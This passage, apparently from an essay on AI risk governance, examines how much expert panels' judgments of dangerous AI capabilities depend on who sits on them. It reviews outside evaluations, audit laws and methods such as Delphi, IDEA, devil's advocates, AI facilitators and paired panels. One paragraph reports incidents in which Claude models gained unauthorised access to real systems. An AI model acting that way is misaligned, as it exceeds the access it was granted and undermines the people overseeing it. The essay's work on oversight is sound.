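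Anthropic had no veto, but it removed from the published assessment of automated research most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing, but an outside panel could not repeat the assessment without the missing evidence.

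Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks evaluators can contribute most here. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, considers companies' current safety claims too imprecise to verify and notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI might escape human control. Cotra concludes that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust their judgment calls. Publication would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to a developer, and it would let any competent group act as another panel. The obstacle is that a company's competitors would most like to see the evidence about how it speeds up its research.

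### The case for common methods

Shared methods make it harder to detect an error that everyone makes, but they also make results comparable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a single process to assess the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to the report.

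If a different panel had assessed each company, a difference between two companies' scores might have reflected only a difference between their panels. If the standard deviation between panels were 12 percentage points, using separate panels would add a typical error of 17 points (12 × √2) to any comparison. When one panel assesses both companies, its severity or leniency shifts both scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. It still biases the panel's judgment of how dangerous one company's models are, and developers need such judgments to apply their thresholds.

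The results for o1 are also a reason for evaluators to use common methods. The two institutes used different exercises, so readers could not tell whether their experts would have disagreed about the same evidence. Two evaluators could avoid this problem by sharing test results but not interpretations until both had written their interpretations down.

Outside reviews can help even before anyone makes a judgment, because preparing evidence for them can expose gaps in a company's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts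 and found no further cases as serious.

### What the law will require

Most outside reviews are still voluntary, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

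How much an audit reveals about panel dependence depends on what the auditor has to decide. Two competent auditors should nearly always agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they will agree less often on whether the results show that a model is safe. An annual audit may also come too late to affect a release, since developers now bring out several models a year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that search for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one.

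None of these rules appears to require two reviewers to judge the same evidence separately. French financial law comes a little closer by requiring companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint at least two auditors from different firms. But the auditors divide the work and sign a joint opinion, so investors never see two verdicts to compare.

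## Procedures that may reduce dependence on the panel

An organiser can change how a panel works to try to make its conclusion depend less on who its members are, or convene a second panel and see how far the two conclusions differ. Advice on these methods is easier to find than evidence. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation*, a project on health decisions, compared existing guidelines and found that nearly all the choices they recommend have little empirical support.

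There is even less evidence from AI. Several AI risk studies have used the IDEA protocol, but all their panels used it, so there was nothing to compare it with. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some panels used one of these procedures to judge a dangerous capability and others did not.

### Written estimates before and after discussion

In the nominal group technique, or estimate-talk-estimate, members write down private estimates before and after a discussion, and the organiser takes the average or median of the final estimates. Some panels end with a simultaneous vote instead.

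In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each method. The groups answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
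| Written estimates before and after discussion | 5.92 |
| Delphi | 5.62 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size. Graefe and Armstrong also say their experiment favoured ordinary meetings, because none of the students had a boss in the room. In earlier trials, Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that written estimates made groups more accurate than an ordinary meeting did, but Fischer found no difference in 1981.

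The main support for simultaneous voting comes from the cascade model and from the signs of herding among drug advisers who voted in turn. But private answers cannot remove differences that come from the discussion. In the 2025 pilot study, the two groups of cybersecurity experts answered privately and still reached very different final judgments.

Having members write down their estimates before the discussion takes only a few minutes. Critics worry that people will defend a number once they have written it down, but members can change their estimates without losing face if the organiser keeps the names private. A member who sticks to an independent judgment at least preserves information that would be lost if they followed the group. The first estimates also show how far the members agreed before the discussion.

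### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Members of a Delphi panel usually exchange anonymous estimates and comments without meeting. Delphi was the only method in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment that was significantly more accurate than a plain average of first estimates. It beat the ordinary meeting on two of the ten questions and never did significantly worse. Among earlier studies of numerical estimates, Graefe and Armstrong count three in which Delphi did better than open discussion, one in which it did worse and two ties.

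Hanea, Burgman and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that Delphi panels can also converge without becoming more accurate. Much seems to depend on what the feedback contains. A list of numbers mainly shows members where the majority is, and Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that members' detailed reasoning gives the best clues to the truth.

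In the cataract study, the mixed panel that worked by mail called many more real operations "uncertain" than the mixed panel that met in person. An operation is also rated "uncertain" when members strongly disagree, so the mail panel may have settled fewer of its disagreements. But the panels had different members, and there was only one of each kind. If working by mail has this effect, a safety panel that never meets would more often conclude that it cannot rule out a danger.

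Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA, a variant of Delphi that adds discussion, on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, which discussed the questions by email. After withdrawals, each group had five to nine members.

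Six of the eight groups became more accurate after discussion, but only slightly. Individuals who changed a best estimate moved closer to the truth about two thirds of the time, but when a group's average changed, it moved closer only 52 percent of the time. Some of the largest individual gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey, noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6, much closer to the correct answer of 0.14.

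The study had no control group, so people's answers might have improved on a second try even without discussion. But a second try seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since people in the auditorium experiment hardly improved on the questions they did not discuss.

Hanea and colleagues used the structured discussion protocol with 150 participants in IARPA's forecasting tournament. The correlation among group members' answers, given what later happened, was effectively the same before and after discussion. If discussion had pushed all of a group's members in one direction, the correlation should have risen. This suggests that structured discussion need not make panels' judgments diverge, at least on questions about world events that resolve within a year.

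The main drawback of these procedures is the time they take. The reef study took five weeks, and 18 of the 76 participants withdrew, mostly because they were too busy. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from experts to estimate a single model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace the five-week process.

OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, warns that discussion between rounds may give the loudest person too much influence. Keeping final estimates private partly addresses this, because nobody has to show the others that they have given in. The reef participants were reluctant to revise, changing their best estimates on a median of only three questions. That reluctance protects a panel from bad arguments but also makes it less responsive to good ones.

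### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is a panel member the organiser asks to argue against the emerging conclusion, whatever they believe. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory experiments found that using a devil's advocate generally led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But sincere dissent seems to work better. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced an assigned devil's advocate.

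One likely reason, given in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), is that people struggle to argue for something they don't believe, so their objections are superficial or less persuasive. A language model may argue an assigned position more easily. The same paper describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' decisions on a risk-prediction task under some conditions.

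Written first estimates are an easy way to find sincere dissenters. In the reef study, the facilitator invited the people with the lowest and highest estimates to explain their reasoning. If all the estimates are close together, the organiser can bring in an outside challenger. An independent team played this role on its own initiative when it attacked DeepMind's safety case. Bringing in a challenger requires an extra meeting and access to the evidence for one more person.

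Asking the challenger for specific claims that the panel can check, such as an error in a test, makes the challenger harder to dismiss. This helps answer the usual objection that the panel will learn to ignore someone whose job is to find faults, because that person will always find some.

These experiments measured ideas and decisions within groups, so a challenger's effect on the spread between panels is unknown. A challenger who raises an argument that a panel would otherwise have missed should move that panel's conclusion closer to those of other panels. A very persuasive challenger who visits only one panel could have the opposite effect.

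### Human and AI facilitators

A facilitator keeps a discussion on the question, draws out quiet members and summarises what people have said. Software can do some of this cheaply. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform where software managed the discussion. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. This is encouraging for keeping costs down, but it doesn't show whether the groups' judgments became more accurate or more alike.

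In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates, a question with a right answer. Each person knew facts that the others lacked, and each person's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. In some groups, a language model that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly.

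Without a facilitator, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups. When the model facilitated, either by writing to everyone or by writing to each member privately, they did so in 26 of 46 groups in each case. Two separate groups would therefore both unanimously choose the best candidate about 32 percent of the time with facilitation and 11 percent without it. This is the most direct evidence that any of these procedures can make panels' conclusions more alike by making them more accurate.

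Some of the gain may still come from agreement alone. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. In some of these groups, the model may only have helped persuade the last member to agree. But groups whose model wrote to everyone shared more of their private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate messages separately from the summaries and prompts.

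Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities and found that AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. The typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. This result is compatible with the previous experiment because that one measured whether groups found a right answer, while this one measured whether they agreed about values.

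The facilitators lowered one charity's share of the money by 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues think the models made unusual proposals more prominent by restating what participants proposed. Participants preferred having a facilitator and felt more included, although speaking time was no more evenly shared. A panel's satisfaction with its facilitator is therefore poor evidence that the facilitator was neutral.

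A facilitator that looks for consensus may be wrong for a safety panel, which needs to hear missing objections more than it needs common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI mediator was better than human mediators at finding common ground and left groups less divided. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of AI facilitation on 16 students in four groups. When the AI sought common ground, two groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. When it presented viewpoints that nobody had raised, most groups became more moderate. Four groups are too few to establish a difference, but the result is consistent with persuasive-arguments theory.

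The most serious objection to AI facilitators is that they may steer the panel. Steering is harder to detect if two panels share a facilitator, because any bias would push both in the same direction. Human chairs steer too, as one did in the grant-review experiment. An organiser can give each panel a different facilitator and keep full transcripts. A developer should also avoid using a model to facilitate the panel assessing it.

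### Two panels that meet only after both have reported

A second panel reveals the first panel's dependence on its members but does not reduce it. Averaging the two panels' conclusions makes the final answer vary less. In the auditorium experiment, averaging a few groups produced most of the benefit of discussion. In the reef study, however, the average of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than a typical group of five to nine. Errors that all the groups shared probably mattered more than the differences between them, though a few extreme answers may also have distorted the larger average.

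Suppose a developer has promised to hold a model back for more safeguards if a small criminal gang using it would have at least a 35 percent chance of breaking into a randomly chosen hospital's network within a month. Ten experts are available. The assessment could run as follows:

1. An organiser who sits on neither panel writes the question, assembles the evidence and records what the developer will do if the panels disagree.
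2. The organiser pairs experts with similar backgrounds and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair joins panel A and which joins panel B.
3. Every expert writes a sealed estimate with reasons.
4. The panels discuss the evidence separately under different chairs, beginning with the members who gave the lowest and highest estimates.
5. Every expert privately writes a final estimate, and each panel files its report.
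6. The panels meet to find the reasons for any gap, without trying to agree on a number.
7. Everyone privately estimates once more, and the organiser publishes these figures beside the earlier ones.

With invented numbers, the first five steps might produce this:

| Panel | Sealed first estimates (%) | Average | Final estimates (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 20, 30, 35, 50 | 30 | 38, 40, 42, 45, 45 | 42 |
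| B | 10, 20, 25, 35, 45 | 27 | 15, 16, 18, 20, 21 | 18 |

The developer would have held the model back if it had convened only panel A, but released it if it had convened only panel B. Before discussion, both panels' averages were below the threshold. The gap between the panels grew from 3 points to 24 during discussion.

At the joint meeting, the experts discover that panel A assumed about 70 percent of hospitals have nobody watching their networks for intruders, while panel B assumed fewer than 10 percent. They then estimate the gang's chances separately for hospitals with watched and unwatched networks. For watched networks, panel A's average is 22 percent and panel B's is 16 percent. For unwatched networks, the averages are 50 and 46 percent.

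The panels therefore agree fairly closely about the model but disagree about hospitals. Their combined estimates are 19 percent for watched networks and 48 percent for unwatched ones, so the overall chance reaches 35 percent only if at least about 55 percent of hospitals leave their networks unwatched. The developer's staff can try to find out how many do.

The committee's report should give each panel's first and final averages, the range of estimates within each panel, the assumption the panels disagreed about, and the revised estimates. The average of the ten final estimates was 30 percent, which is below the threshold. Reporting only that average would have hidden that every member of one panel had put the model above the threshold.

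Joint meetings won't always produce agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts barely changed each other's views after the organisers merged their teams. The developer therefore needs a rule for disagreements that persist. The table assumes that panels' averages are normally distributed around the common value with a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Rule | Releases a model with a common value of 45% | Holds back a model with a common value of 25% |
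|---|---|---|
| Follow a single panel | 20% | 20% |
| Follow the average of two panels | 12% | 12% |
| Hold back if either panel reaches 35% | 4% | 36% |
| Hold back only if both panels reach 35% | 36% | 4% |

Averaging the panels' judgments reduces both wrongful releases and unnecessary delays. Holding the model back if either panel's judgment reaches the threshold prevents most wrongful releases but delays many more harmless models. A developer that considers a wrongful release much worse than a delay should choose that rule, and do so before it knows which panel is which.

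### Experts, secrecy and deadlines

Few people understand both AI and hacking or biology, so experts for a second panel may be hard to find. However, the worked example needs no more experts than a single panel of ten. Organisers may also be able to recruit more widely than they think. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. That finding may not apply to a technical report on a new AI model, which some people could not follow at all.

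Developers could also reserve second panels for models that seem close to a threshold. They would still need to send a few randomly chosen, apparently clear cases to a second panel, because a panel that has missed a serious problem will think the case is clear.

Splitting ten people into two panels doesn't increase the number who see confidential evidence. Outside experts need access too, but a company can grant it, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows. Colleagues on different panels may be tempted to share what their panels discussed, and the simplest precaution is to hold both discussions at the same time.

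Running the panels simultaneously also saves time, because only the joint meeting and the last round of estimates add to the schedule, perhaps by a day or two. OpenAI was uncertain about Astra for 25 days, which would have been long enough for the whole procedure. If a deadline leaves no time, the developer can act on the more worried panel's estimate until the joint meeting takes place.

A developer could also abuse the procedure by convening several panels and reporting only the most lenient. For the model with a common value of 45 percent, a single panel has a 20 percent chance of falling below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of three panels does so is 49 percent. Medical journals faced a similar problem when drug companies published only their favourable trials, and since 2005 leading journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Developers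 could likewise register each panel with an outside body before it meets and commit to publishing every result. The outside body should also choose the pool of experts, because a coin toss cannot produce two balanced panels if the developer has invited only people who are likely to say yes.
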